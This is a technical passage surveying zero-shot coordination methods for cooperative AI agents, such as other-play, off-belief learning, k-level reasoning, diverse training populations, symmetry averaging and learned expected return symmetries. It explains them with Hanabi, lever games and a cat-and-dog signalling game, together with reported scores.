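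A better tie-breaking function would fix this case. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that all principals might share a natural bias toward simple policies, which would lead them to "repeat" without an arbitrary choice. They accept conventions of this kind, such as returning to an action that has already worked. The asymmetric game is harder because tie-breaking can only choose among optimal policies, and the policy they want is not one of them.

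The LFC problem is arguably a reasonable one if principals really can agree on any algorithm, since refusing to use that agreement would lose half a point per game in the asymmetric game. The objection is that they usually can't, or that agreeing on a random network is too close to agreeing on the policy itself. The formal problem doesn't distinguish between agreeing on an algorithm and agreeing on a policy. For example, an algorithm that simply lists "repeat" as the answer to the two-stage game is also optimal there, and it needs no training.

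### Sharing ideas but not code

Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter setting. The principals may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on implementation details such as random seeds, parameters or code. Each principal writes their own program and uses it to train an agent on a randomly chosen task. Other-play fits this setting because two teams could independently implement the idea of training with randomly relabelled partners.

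Tie-breaking with a random network does not fit label-free coordination, because its result depends on the network's weights, which depend on its seed and the number and size of its layers. If each principal drew their own network for the two-stage game, and networks preferred "repeat" and "switch" equally often, the principals would choose the same policy only half the time, so their average score would return to 0 however many policies they trained.

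Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they have no straightforward way to formalize it. An instruction's length is a poor guide, because "use seed 0 in this standard software" is as short as "repeat what worked". A rule such as "prefer policies whose actions are highly correlated" is harder to classify. It sounds like a general principle, but there are several ways to measure correlation, and they would favour different policies in some tasks.

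The LFC problem gives every algorithm an exact score, and researchers can prove that an algorithm is optimal. The revised setting is closer to what researchers want, but it allows no exact scores or proofs of optimality. Testing also takes more work, because several teams must write their own versions of each method. In the nearest substitute so far, Wolski and colleagues varied the code of other-play themselves and found no meaningful loss between versions in one environment.

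Arbitrary tie-breaking may still be practical where a central authority can recommend one rule to everyone. Treutlein and colleagues consider cases where joint training is impossible and the principals have no common labels. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might be unable to make rival firms train their software together, but could publish a fixed scoring network for all of them to use. Unlike a rule about which side to drive on, the same network could settle ties in many tasks, including some that nobody had foreseen when it was published. Every firm would still have to train enough policies to find the preferred one, and the agreement would not help the cars coordinate with pedestrians or human drivers.

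## Training agents to assume less about their partners, 2021 to 2022

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries and cannot remove codes that relabelling leaves intact. From 2021, researchers looked for ways to prevent arbitrary conventions without using symmetries. Their methods change the partner an agent learns from. In off-belief learning, the agent treats its partner's earlier moves as if they were random. Other methods train the agent with simpler partners or with many different ones.

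### The cat-and-dog game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, illustrated the problem with a small signalling game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob cannot. Alice moves first and has four options:

- turn on a light that Bob can see, which is free;
- leave the light off, which is also free;
- remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which costs the team 5;
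- quit, which ends the game with a reward of 1.

If Alice doesn't quit, Bob either names the pet or quits for a reward of 0.5. The team gains 10 if he names it correctly and loses 10 if he names it incorrectly. Researchers have since tested language models on the game. The payoffs differ in later papers, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

Self-play agents learn to signal the animal with the light and score 10 points, but "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten runs, about half the pairings scored 10 and the other half lost 10. The agents would have scored 5 every time by removing the barrier.

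Other-play would also lead the agents to remove the barrier, if its designer supplied the symmetry that swaps "on" and "off". But small changes to the game would make it fail. If cats were slightly more common than dogs and the light used a little electricity, no relabelling would leave the game unchanged, so other-play would be the same as self-play. The two codes would still be almost equally good, and separate runs could learn either.

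### Treating past actions as random

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed base policy π₀, which usually picks every action at random. It produces a new policy π₁ that acts as well as possible, assuming that everyone has followed π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on.

As before, let τ be what the acting agent has seen and done. Let h be a complete history of the game, including what the agent cannot see, and let B₀(h | τ) be the probability of h given τ if all past actions came from π₀. The value of action a is

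Q(a | τ) = Σ_h B₀(h | τ) · E[ R(s, a) + V₁(h′) ].

Here s is the current state in history h, h′ is the history after the action, and V₁(h′) is the reward the team can expect from then on if everyone follows π₁. The new policy chooses actions according to their values:

π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | τ)/λ).

The number λ is small and positive. The best action gets nearly all the probability, and equally good actions get equal shares.

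One can analyse the cat-and-dog game backwards from Bob's move. A random Alice turns on the light equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it. Naming a pet then earns 0 on average, and he prefers to quit. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and knows what it is, regardless of how she chose her move.

| Alice's action | Bob's belief | Bob's reply | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
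| Light on or off | Cat and dog equally likely | Quits | 0.5 |
| Quit | – | – | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | Certain | Names the pet | −5 + 10 = 5 |

Alice expects Bob to reply in this way, so she removes the barrier. She learned to do so in all ten of Hu and colleagues' runs, and the agents earned 5 both with their own partners and with agents from other runs.

Hu and colleagues call such a policy grounded. A grounded agent uses only what the environment reveals and draws no conclusions from its partner's choice of action. For example, a grounded Hanabi player who is told that a card is green learns only that the card is green. Concluding that it is also playable would require assumptions about how the partner gives hints. Grounded agents can still communicate on purpose, as Alice does when she gives up reward to show Bob the pet. Any base policy that ignores private information leads to the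 same grounded result, because its actions cannot reveal anything private.

### Why every run reaches the same policy

In self-play, Bob's interpretation of the light and Alice's use of it depend on each other. Several conventions can be consistent in this way, and which one the agents learn is a matter of chance. Off-belief learning removes this mutual dependence because Bob's beliefs depend only on π₀, which never changes during training.

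The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Hu and colleagues assume that the game has a limited length and that players take turns. An agent's history only gets longer, so no situation can lead back to itself. After the last move no reward remains, so the future value is zero. In any earlier situation, if π₁ is already settled for every situation that can follow, Q has exactly one value for each action, because the beliefs come from π₀ and the future values come from the settled part of π₁. The formula for π₁ turns these values into exactly one set of probabilities. Repeating this step back to the first move determines the whole policy.

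The positive λ matters because if agents simply took the best action, separate runs could choose differently between two equally good actions.

Uniform random play is the same under every labelling of a task. When off-belief learning uses it as the base policy π₀, relabelling the task only relabels the learned policy. The method therefore produces a symmetry-equivariant policy without needing a list of symmetries. The policy's score cannot exceed the best other-play value, but principals who agree on π₀ and λ have no ties to break.

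### Hanabi without conventions

Hanabi has too many histories for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a second neural network, the belief model, on games played by π₀ to predict a player's own hand from what that player has seen. For example, if an agent learns from a hint that its third card is red, the belief model samples a hand that fits the hint, using the probabilities that would apply if a random player had given the hint. The training program then simulates the agent's next action with this hand and the partner's reply under the current π₁, and uses the result to update the agent.

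The real game continues in parallel and supplies the next situation. Even if the partner gave the hint because the red card was playable, the imaginary hands do not reflect that reason, so the agent gains nothing by acting on it. Hu and colleagues note that giving an ordinary agent the grounded beliefs as extra information would not be enough, because the agents could still build conventions around them.

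The first policy, called level 1, averaged 20.92 points in self-play, with teams scoring zero if they lost all their lives. The best ordinary self-play agents in the same paper averaged 24.27, so conventions seem to be worth a little over three points in two-player Hanabi. Level-1 agents fully knew more than 60 percent of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of another 28 percent, but the cards Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their colour.

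### Bringing conventions back in a fixed order

The same procedure can be repeated with level 1 as the base policy. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them. Level-1 agents choose useful actions and share useful facts, so the level-2 agent can infer something from their choices. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, for example, it has probably seen something that makes the move bad. Level 3 uses level 2 as its base policy, and so on. Each level adds one step of inference to a policy that, in theory, is already the same in every training run.

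Hu and colleagues also prove that each level scores at least as well as the one before, apart from a possible loss that shrinks to zero as λ does. They trained four levels in Hanabi, with five seeds for each. The other-play agents in the table had the same network and the auxiliary card-prediction task. Hu and colleagues trained Clone Bot to imitate moves from online games between people, as a stand-in for human players.

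| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

By level 4, the agents score almost as well in self-play as other-play agents do, and two points higher with partners they did not train with. The advantage is larger with three players, where level 4 averaged 23.02 in cross-play and other-play averaged 17.36. Even level 1, which has no conventions, scores much higher with Clone Bot than other-play does.

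The higher levels do commit to particular conventions. These no longer depend on chance, but they can still be wrong for a given partner. From level 2 to level 4, the average score rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with an agent that signals mostly by colour, but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with one that signals mostly by rank.

In the cat-and-dog game, further levels should change nothing. A level-1 Alice removes the barrier almost every time, and when she does use the light, she treats cats and dogs alike, so a level-2 Bob would learn nothing from it either. The team stays at 5 and never learns the light code that would earn 10, which is the right outcome for strangers. In practice, Hu and colleagues found that their runs began to differ at higher levels, because some situations came up so rarely that the agents learned them badly, and each new level amplified the errors.

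### Lever games and conventions formed during play

The uniqueness proof holds only if players take turns. If two players choose between two matching levers at the same time, neither has a past action to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either lever.

Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move in turn, with the first move hidden from the second player until both have chosen. This restores uniqueness, but the result can be poor. In the ten-lever game, the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each of the better levers earns 1/10 on average and the odd lever earns 0.09. With a small enough λ, the second player picks one of the nine better levers at random. The first player expects this and does the same, so they earn 1/9 on average. A second level starts from that policy and changes nothing, so off-belief learning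 never finds the odd lever.

Off-belief learning has another weakness, which appears in the two-stage lever game of Treutlein and colleagues. After two agents pull the same lever, both could pull it again in the next round, and other-play agents that share this habit earn 1/2 on average. An off-belief learner assumes that its partner's latest pull was random, whatever happened in the round before. Every lever then has the same expected value, so both agents keep pulling at random and earn 0. Further levels of off-belief learning do not help, because they start from the same random play.

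Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions in the middle of a game, which off-belief learning does not capture. The method also needs a simulator that can restart the game from an imagined situation. Such a simulator is easy to build for a card game but may be hard to build for a task in the physical world.

### Repairing the belief model

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) traced some of the differences between runs to the belief model, which learns from games played by agents at one level but is then used in training on games played by agents at the next. The mismatch is greatest at the start, because random players lose their lives quickly and score close to zero, while level-1 agents play long games and score about 20 points. A belief model trained only on random play has had few long games to learn from, and in unfamiliar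 situations it may produce hands that contradict what all the players already know.

To make the problem easier to see, Cui and colleagues tested a harder version of Hanabi with two lives, in which impossible imaginary hands could corrupt the training data. In this version, the ordinary belief model produced a possible hand only about 83 percent of the time.

The fix trains the belief model on situations from the next level's games, but the model still learns to infer the hidden cards as if the old policy had acted. At each turn, the current belief model fills in the hidden cards. The old policy then makes the next move in this imagined game, and the outcome becomes a training example. With this change, the model produced hands that were possible more than 99.5 percent of the time, and the level-1 cross-play score in the harder game rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

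A second change makes the agent familiar with more situations by letting it practise with partners from the levels just above and below its own. It does not learn these partners' private codes, because it still interprets every past action as if the base policy had taken it.

In the standard game with three lives, plain off-belief learning's cross-play score peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 at level 5. With both changes, the score kept rising, to 24.30 at level 5. The difference between self-play and cross-play fell from 1.28 percent of the self-play score to 0.16 percent. The gain in points is small because the plain method was already close to its own self-play score, but it supports the theory by showing that much of the remaining difference between runs was training error. Cui and colleagues describe their procedures as rough approximations with no guarantee of reaching the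 exact solution. In 2025, ordinary training with a strong bonus for random actions set new cross-play records.

### Reasoning one step ahead of a simpler partner

K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural economics, also starts from a player that acts at random, called level 0. Level 1 is a best response to level 0, level 2 is a best response to level 1, and so on. In principle, level 0 determines every higher level, so separate runs should agree. Unlike an agent trained with off-belief learning, a level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random.

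This matters in the cat-and-dog game. If Alice removes the barrier for a Bob who picks one of his three options at random, the team loses 4.83 on average, because his choice usually doesn't match what he sees. Alice does better by quitting, which earns 1. If Bob trains with an Alice who always quits, he never gets a turn, so chance determines how he would respond to the light. If he happens to say "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, an Alice trained with him can use the light as a signal and earn 10. Hu and colleagues tested cognitive hierarchies, a related method whose agents respond to a mixture of all lower levels. Their agents went straight from quitting to an arbitrary code and never learned to remove the barrier.

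In one of the hierarchies that Hu and colleagues tried in Hanabi in 2020, the fifth level averaged 7.22 points in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play. They concluded in hindsight that such methods were bound to fail in the lever game. With a random partner, each of the nine better levers earns 0.1 on average and the tenth earns 0.09, so the level-1 agent picks one of the nine arbitrarily. Agents at every later level copy that choice, so separate runs match one time in nine.

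Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried again with faster, large-scale training in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They first followed the usual schedule, training each level for 24 hours and then keeping it fixed while the next one trained. This alone produced a cross-play score of 17.17 at level 5, so the poor results of 2020 probably had a lot to do with how the agents were trained. Cui and colleagues then trained all five levels at once for 24 hours, with each level regularly fetching the newest version of the one below.

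| How the levels trained | Self-play | Cross-play | Level 5 with its own level 4 | Level 5 with level 4 from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 16.97 | 17.17 | 22.77 | 17.04 |
| All at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 23.47 | 23.16 |
| All at once, with an added best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | – | – |

The last two columns show the problem with the usual schedule. A level-5 agent trained with one unchanging level-4 partner learns that partner's habits. It scores 22.77 with that partner but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It loses all three lives in 0.4 percent of games with its own partner and in about 20 percent with the others. In more than 90 percent of these lost games, the agent had assigned a positive value to the card play that ended the game and negative values to the harmless alternatives, evidently because it had never learned to judge such situations.

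When all levels train together, each level's partner starts out close to random and becomes more predictable, so its actions over the whole of training are less consistent than those of any finished agent. Inconsistent actions reveal less about hidden cards, so the learner has to rely more on grounded information. Cui and colleagues checked this by training networks to predict a player's cards from level-1 games. The prediction error was 1.70 when the games came from ten stages of the level-1 agent's training, and 1.58 when they came only from the finished agent. Simultaneous training therefore brings the beliefs in k-level reasoning somewhat closer to those that off-belief learning imposes directly.

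The third row adds an agent that learns to play well with the whole ladder, especially the top two levels. This agent averaged 16.59 points with Clone Bot, compared with 15.86 for level 5 of the ladder and 13.03 for the older schedule. Training it requires neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can restart imagined games. But training the levels together doesn't help agents pick out the odd lever, so the 2020 objection still holds.

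### Learning one policy for many partners

The added best response is an example of population training, in which one agent learns to cooperate with several partners. The partners must differ in ways that matter, or the agent has no reason to give up the habits it shares with one of them. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore rewarded a population for its variety. They train n partners π₁ to πₙ together with a common best response β, and maximise

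Σᵢ [ J(β, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ] + J(β, β) + αD.

The J terms reward β for success with every partner, and reward each agent for success with itself. The number α sets the weight of the diversity term D. In its basic form,

D = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ log( P(h | πᵢ) / P̄(h) ) ],

where h is the record of a game played by πᵢ and P̄(h) is the average probability of that record over the n partners. D is zero if all partners behave alike, and log n if no two of them could ever produce the same record. In long games, one trivial change of action can be enough to make two records different. Lupu and colleagues therefore also allow D to compare shorter stretches of play.

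They tested the method on a game in which one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Column 1 earns 1 with either row 1 or row 2. Each row from 3 to 10 earns 1 only with the column of the same number, and almost nothing with any other. Two different partners can both earn 1 with the same best response only if one picks row 1, the other picks row 2, and both pick column 1. All fifty runs, each with two diverse partners, reached this solution, and their best responses earned 1 when paired with one another. Without the diversity term, population training scored barely above chance, no better than separate self-play runs.

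The ten levers have no such solution. Suppose there are two partners and every agent always pulls the same lever:

| Partners' levers | Best response pulls | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 3 | 4 + 0.69α |
| Odd and 3 | 3 | 3.9 + 0.69α |
| Odd and odd | Odd | 4.5 |

If α is below about 1.4, all the agents settle on one of the better levers. If it is higher, the partners spread out and β copies one of them. β does not learn to pull the odd lever in either case, and best responses from separate runs match one time in nine. More partners would not help, because varied partners that all break the tie between the better levers arbitrarily still give β no reason to avoid breaking it.

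Training with a population of partners can help if the task has a safe option. Suppose an eleventh lever earns the team 0.5 whenever either player pulls it. If three partners pull three different better levers, copying one of them earns 1/3 on average, so the best response is to pull the safe lever. Two agents trained this way in separate runs also earn 0.5 together, though this is less than the 0.9 they would earn with other-play. If all three partners had settled on the same lever, the best response would have been to copy them, which would usually fail with a new partner.

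Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in a fuller study of the same title, combined the two methods in Hanabi by building their populations from other-play agents, which requires knowing the game's colour symmetries. Individual other-play agents averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Training best responses to a pool of these agents barely changed the average, to 23.66, but adding the diversity term raised it to 24.09. The 23.65 baseline is also well above the 21.77 and 22.07 that other-play had scored in other papers, so differences in training can matter as much as the choice of method.

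### More partners, and partners that differ more

Researchers have since found many ways to create varied partners, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists several. Fictitious Co-Play trains pairs from different seeds and keeps copies from early, middle and late training, so the partners differ in skill. Maximum Entropy Population-based training rewards the population for being unpredictable as a whole. A third approach gives each partner random extra rewards, so the partners develop different preferences.

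It is unclear what kind of variety helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) argues that measures like D ignore the task's reward. In Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen, two cooks may take different routes to do the same job. Such measures count the cooks as different, although a partner would hardly need to treat them differently. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) trains a population of agents alongside a population of partners. Replacing its usual diversity measure with the one from trajectory diversity made little difference to the results.

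In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) paired 30 self-play agents in Hanabi and measured how often each new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91.

Yu and colleagues made the training partner less reliable, since a developer cannot make strangers more similar to it. In the last fifth of training, they replaced 20 percent of the partner's actions with random ones, which takes much less computation than training a population of agents. Average cross-play scores rose for all three self-play methods, from 13.55 to 15.72, from 7.70 to 11.38, and from 14.12 to 14.70, though the last gain is within the margin of error. In the same experiments, other-play lowered the average scores of all three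 methods, the reverse of the 2020 result.

Tests of larger and more varied populations in 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that earlier populations were too small. They simulated many partners with one network, in which all partners share the main part but each has its own small set of final layers. The training rewards these partners for choosing different actions in the same situation. In a game with 50 rows and 50 columns, every tested method scored much lower in cross-play than in self-play with a population of two, but a larger population greatly improved the new method's cross-play scores.

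By contrast, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained an Overcooked agent with a more varied population than earlier methods had produced, and it coordinated worse with strangers. They built the population using quality-diversity algorithms, which search for policies that are both good and different from each other. After comparing several measures of diversity, they concluded that a training population's diversity is a poor indicator of how well an agent will work with new partners.

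## Building symmetries into networks and learning them from play, 2022 to 2025

In other-play, a network trains on randomly relabelled games and has to learn that the labels carry no information. The designer also has to know which relabellings to use. Two later methods, both with Darius Muglich of the University of Oxford as first author, each remove one of these requirements. The 2022 method builds the symmetries into the network, and the 2025 method learns suitable relabellings from play.

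### Averaging over relabelled copies

To make a policy exactly symmetry-equivariant, Muglich and colleagues run several copies of the same network at every turn. Each copy receives the agent's history under a different relabelling, the program translates each copy's output back to the original labels, and the agent acts on the average. If G is the set of relabellings and |G| is their number, the averaged policy is

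S(π)(a | τ) = (1/|G|) Σ_g π(g(a) | g(τ)).

Suppose an agent sees a card that is either red or green and has to name a colour to its partner. Training has left it with a lopsided policy, and G contains two relabellings, one that changes nothing and one that swaps the colours:

| Card | Colour named | Original policy | Copy with colours swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
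| Red | Green | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Green | Red | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Green | Green | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The original agent names the right colour for 90 percent of red cards but only 40 percent of green ones. The averaged agent names the right colour for 65 percent of each. Swapping the colours again would only exchange the two middle columns, so the average would stay the same.

The general proof uses the same reordering of symmetries as the other-play theorem. Relabelling the input by a further symmetry h only reorders the terms of the sum, so the average is relabelled by h but otherwise unchanged, as equivariance requires. This works only if G is a group, meaning that it contains the reverse of each member and the combination of any two.

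Muglich and colleagues also prove that averaging does not change a policy that is already equivariant, because all the copies then give the same output. The network can therefore still represent every equivariant policy that it could before averaging. The idea of averaging came from work on single-agent tasks, where van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues had used it to make individual network layers equivariant in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*. Muglich and colleagues extended it to whole networks, including those with memory. They also average the copies' memories, which worked slightly better than keeping only the unrelabelled copy's memory.

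### Symmetry does not guarantee good play

The formula doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so a developer can average a policy after training. The averaged policy is always equivariant, but it may play badly. In the lever game, averaging "always pull lever 3" over all reorderings of the nine better levers gives an agent that picks one of the nine at random. Its score with its own partner falls from 1 to 1/9, and its score with strangers stays at 1/9. The agent never pulls the odd lever, because none of the averaged copies does.

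A year earlier, Treutlein and colleagues had defined a similar operation that keeps one random relabelling for the whole game, so its score equals the other-play value of the original policy. Averaging again at every turn does not guarantee this score.

A developer can also put the averaging in place before training, so that learning searches only among equivariant policies. The best such policy in the lever game is to pull the odd lever, and Muglich and colleagues expect agents trained this way to find it. But whether they do depends on where they start. With a partner like itself, an agent gains from pulling the odd lever more often only if it already pulls it more than about 11 percent of the time. An agent that starts by pulling all ten levers equally often pulls the odd one only 10 percent of the time, so exact learning steps would slowly move it towards the nine better levers and a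 payoff of 1/9. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021) proved that in games with a common payoff, any local optimum among symmetric strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The 1/9 outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing alone.

### Hanabi scores before and after averaging

Running 120 copies of a network for the 120 colour symmetries of Hanabi takes a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used two smaller groups of symmetries. With the five colours arranged in a circle, the smaller group contains the five rotations and the larger one adds the five reflections. They averaged each of four kinds of already trained agents over these symmetries, including independent Q-learners, which each learn the value of their own actions separately. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero.

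| Agents | Cross-play before | With 5 relabellings | With 10 relabellings | Games lost before | Games lost with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| SAD + other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

Averaging over ten relabellings raised every score without further training. The gains for the first three kinds of agents are statistically clear, but the small gain for off-belief learning could be due to chance. One independent Q-learner had used a hint of one colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the hand, and after averaging it played more consistently across colours.

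The other-play agents had trained on all 120 rearrangements and still improved with averaging, so training had not made them fully equivariant. But they gained only about one point and remained more than seven points below their self-play score. Averaging cannot remove a code in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because all the copies follow it. The small gain therefore suggests that other-play agents coordinate poorly with each other more because of such codes than because they treat the colours unequally. A later experiment supports this. Averaging a different set of other-play agents over the game's colour symmetries raised their median cross-play score only from 8.14 to 8.70.

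Muglich and colleagues warn that averaging can also do harm. If a policy behaves very differently under each relabelling, the average of many copies is close to random play, which is equivariant but useless. They suggest this is why SAD agents lost slightly more games with ten relabellings than with five, although the figures, 82.0 and 81.9 percent, are too close to show anything.

They also trained ten new agents for each group, drawing random relabellings from that group during training and averaging over it in the test. These agents scored 15.45 with the group of five and 16.08 with the group of ten, compared with 15.32 for the older other-play agents. This does not establish that the new training is better, because even the larger difference, 0.76, is about as large as its standard error, and the agents also differed in network design. The older agents came from four designs, while the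 new ones all shared the simplest, with which other-play agents had coordinated almost perfectly in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The new agents with ten relabellings lost fewer games than the older agents, 19.7 percent against 30.8, but averaged about 20 points in the games they did not lose, compared with 22. Muglich and colleagues caution that cross-play averages vary greatly from one group of agents to another, and that even the batch size or the number of processors can change them.

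### Why symmetries are hard to find

Averaging still requires a list of symmetries, though a partial list is enough if it forms a group. A small game shows why such a list is hard to make. Two players each name a node in any given graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them. The team earns 2 if they name the same node, 1 if a link joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise. A relabelling of the nodes preserves these payoffs only if both players use the same new names and linked nodes stay linked. The game therefore has exactly the same symmetries as the graph, apart from exchanging the players.

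If a single game of this kind contains two separate connected graphs, some symmetry of the game swaps them if and only if they are identical apart from the names of their nodes. A general method for finding the symmetries of a task would therefore also solve the graph isomorphism problem.

Trying every relabelling is hopeless in a game like Hanabi. In the two-player version, each player has 20 possible actions, which can be reordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, even before counting relabellings of the observations. *Expected Return Symmetries* cites a 2008 analysis by Shravan Narayanamurthy and Balaraman Ravindran for the point that finding symmetries automatically can be infeasible in large tasks. The paper's own method checks whether a transformed policy still scores well, which is easier than testing for an exact symmetry.

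### A wider class of transformations

Expected return symmetries are defined using policies that try every action but choose better ones more often. Let Q(τ, a) be the reward an agent can expect after history τ if it takes action a and everyone then follows the joint policy π. The policy π is Boltzmann exploratory if every agent turns these values into action probabilities by the same exponential formula as in off-belief learning, with a positive temperature α in place of λ. A higher temperature means more exploration. The best of these policies are those with the highest self-play score. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that turns each of the best policies into another of them. Every symmetry of the task is an expected return symmetry, because it preserves both the score and the values Q.

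The 2025 paper *Expected Return Symmetries* illustrated the idea with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can signal the animal to Bob with a light or remove a barrier, which reduces the reward by 5. Turning the light on earns her an extra 0.01, and Bob earns 10 for correctly naming a cat but 11 for a dog. These differences leave the game without symmetries, so ordinary other-play cannot prevent opposite light codes. Each code earns about 10.5, and swapping "on" and "off" turns one into the other. If training applies this swap to a random half of the games, either code averages only about 0.25. Other-play with the swap therefore leads Alice to remove the barrier, which earns 5.5.

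The same game shows why the definition needs Boltzmann exploration. If agents instead took the best action most of the time and chose among the others with equal probability, Alice would remove the barrier and quit equally often, because both are worse than using the light when the two players share a code. Swapping the two actions would then leave the score unchanged and count as a symmetry, although only removing the barrier helps Bob. A Boltzmann policy removes the barrier more often than it quits, so swapping them lowers its score.

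The light swap does not exactly fit the definition, because it attaches the extra 0.01 to the other signal and slightly changes the values Q. A revision of *Expected Return Symmetries* uses a game in which the match is exact. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 0, the team earns 1 immediately. If both choose 1, it earns 1 a step later. If they choose differently, it earns nothing. Swapping the two actions is not a symmetry of the task, because it changes when the team is rewarded.

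Let x be the probability that each agent chooses 0. Choosing 0 earns x on average and choosing 1 earns 1 − x, so a Boltzmann policy has to satisfy

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/α)).

For α = 0.25, the solutions are x = 0.5, x ≈ 0.979 and x ≈ 0.021. Two agents with x = 0.5 match half the time, while two agents that share either of the other values match 96 percent of the time, so those two values are the best exploratory policies. Swapping the actions turns each into the other, so the swap is an expected return symmetry even though it is not a symmetry of the task.

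Leaving the actions unchanged preserves the score in this game just as well as swapping them, so researchers added a small bias against it. The learning procedure found the swap only with this bias.

The game also shows a weakness of the wider class. Once other-play includes the swap, a partner chooses 0 in half of all games whatever its policy is, so every policy earns 1/2. Yet strangers could earn 1 every time by both choosing the action that gives its reward sooner, which they can identify without labels. Treating the two actions as interchangeable discards this information, as treating all ten levers as interchangeable does in the lever game.

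*Expected Return Symmetries* recommends a class of transformations that is broad enough to cover the partners an agent may meet but excludes transformations that turn good policies into bad ones. Other-play is the same as self-play if the class is empty, and if it includes every conceivable transformation, the agent learns the best response to a random player. Designers also may not choose the class to suit a particular task, because that would amount to agreeing on a policy in advance.

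### Learning the transformations

Each principal searches for transformations independently, using only simulated play. In Hanabi, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train six self-play policies with different seeds, using a bonus for random actions to keep them exploratory.
2. Pick two of the 20 actions to swap, the same two for both players. Of the 190 possible pairs, the procedure tries 64 at random.
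3. For each pair, train a neural network that translates observations so that the six policies still score well with the two actions swapped. The policies themselves stay fixed.
4. Keep the 11 transformations with the highest scores.
5. Repeat the search with 64 more pairs and two further requirements. A transformation should preserve the score when combined with those from step 4, and applying it twice should restore the original observation. Keep the best 11 again.
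6. Train five policies with other-play, using these 11 transformations, and send the one with the highest self-play score to meet its partners.

If step 2 swaps "hint red" and "hint green", for example, the translator has to present red cards as green and green cards as red. This swap is a true symmetry, so it preserves the score exactly. If step 2 swaps a hint with a card play, the translator has to make the policy choose that hint when the team should play the card. There may be no perfect way to do this, but step 3 looks for the translator that comes closest.

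In the three-lever game, which is small enough to search completely, five principals each recovered exactly the six reorderings of the levers. The Hanabi transformations are only approximate. The original policies averaged 24.04 points in self-play, and true symmetries would have left that score unchanged. When the researchers applied learned transformations to six policies not used in the search, the average was 23.32 with one transformation, 22.16 with two in a row and 20.94 with three. Without the extra requirements of step 5, the averages were lower, at 22.88, 21.10 and 20.36. Forkel and colleagues add that the procedure is not guaranteed to find all the true symmetries.

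The search also takes a lot of computation. The second round alone uses 2.25 billion simulated steps for each of the 64 pairs of actions, or 144 billion in total.

### Eleven learned transformations against 120 symmetries

In Hanabi, *Expected Return Symmetries* compares three groups of five agents. All the agents learned with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent gradually makes its more successful actions more likely.

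| Training | Self-play | Average cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| IPPO + other-play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| IPPO + other-play with 11 learned transformations | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Ordinary agents from different runs typically lost nearly every game. Giving other-play the complete list of true symmetries roughly doubled their average score, while the 11 learned transformations raised it more than fivefold but lowered the self-play score by 0.3 points. Each principal had learned its own transformations from its own policies, so the agents could work together without having identical sets.

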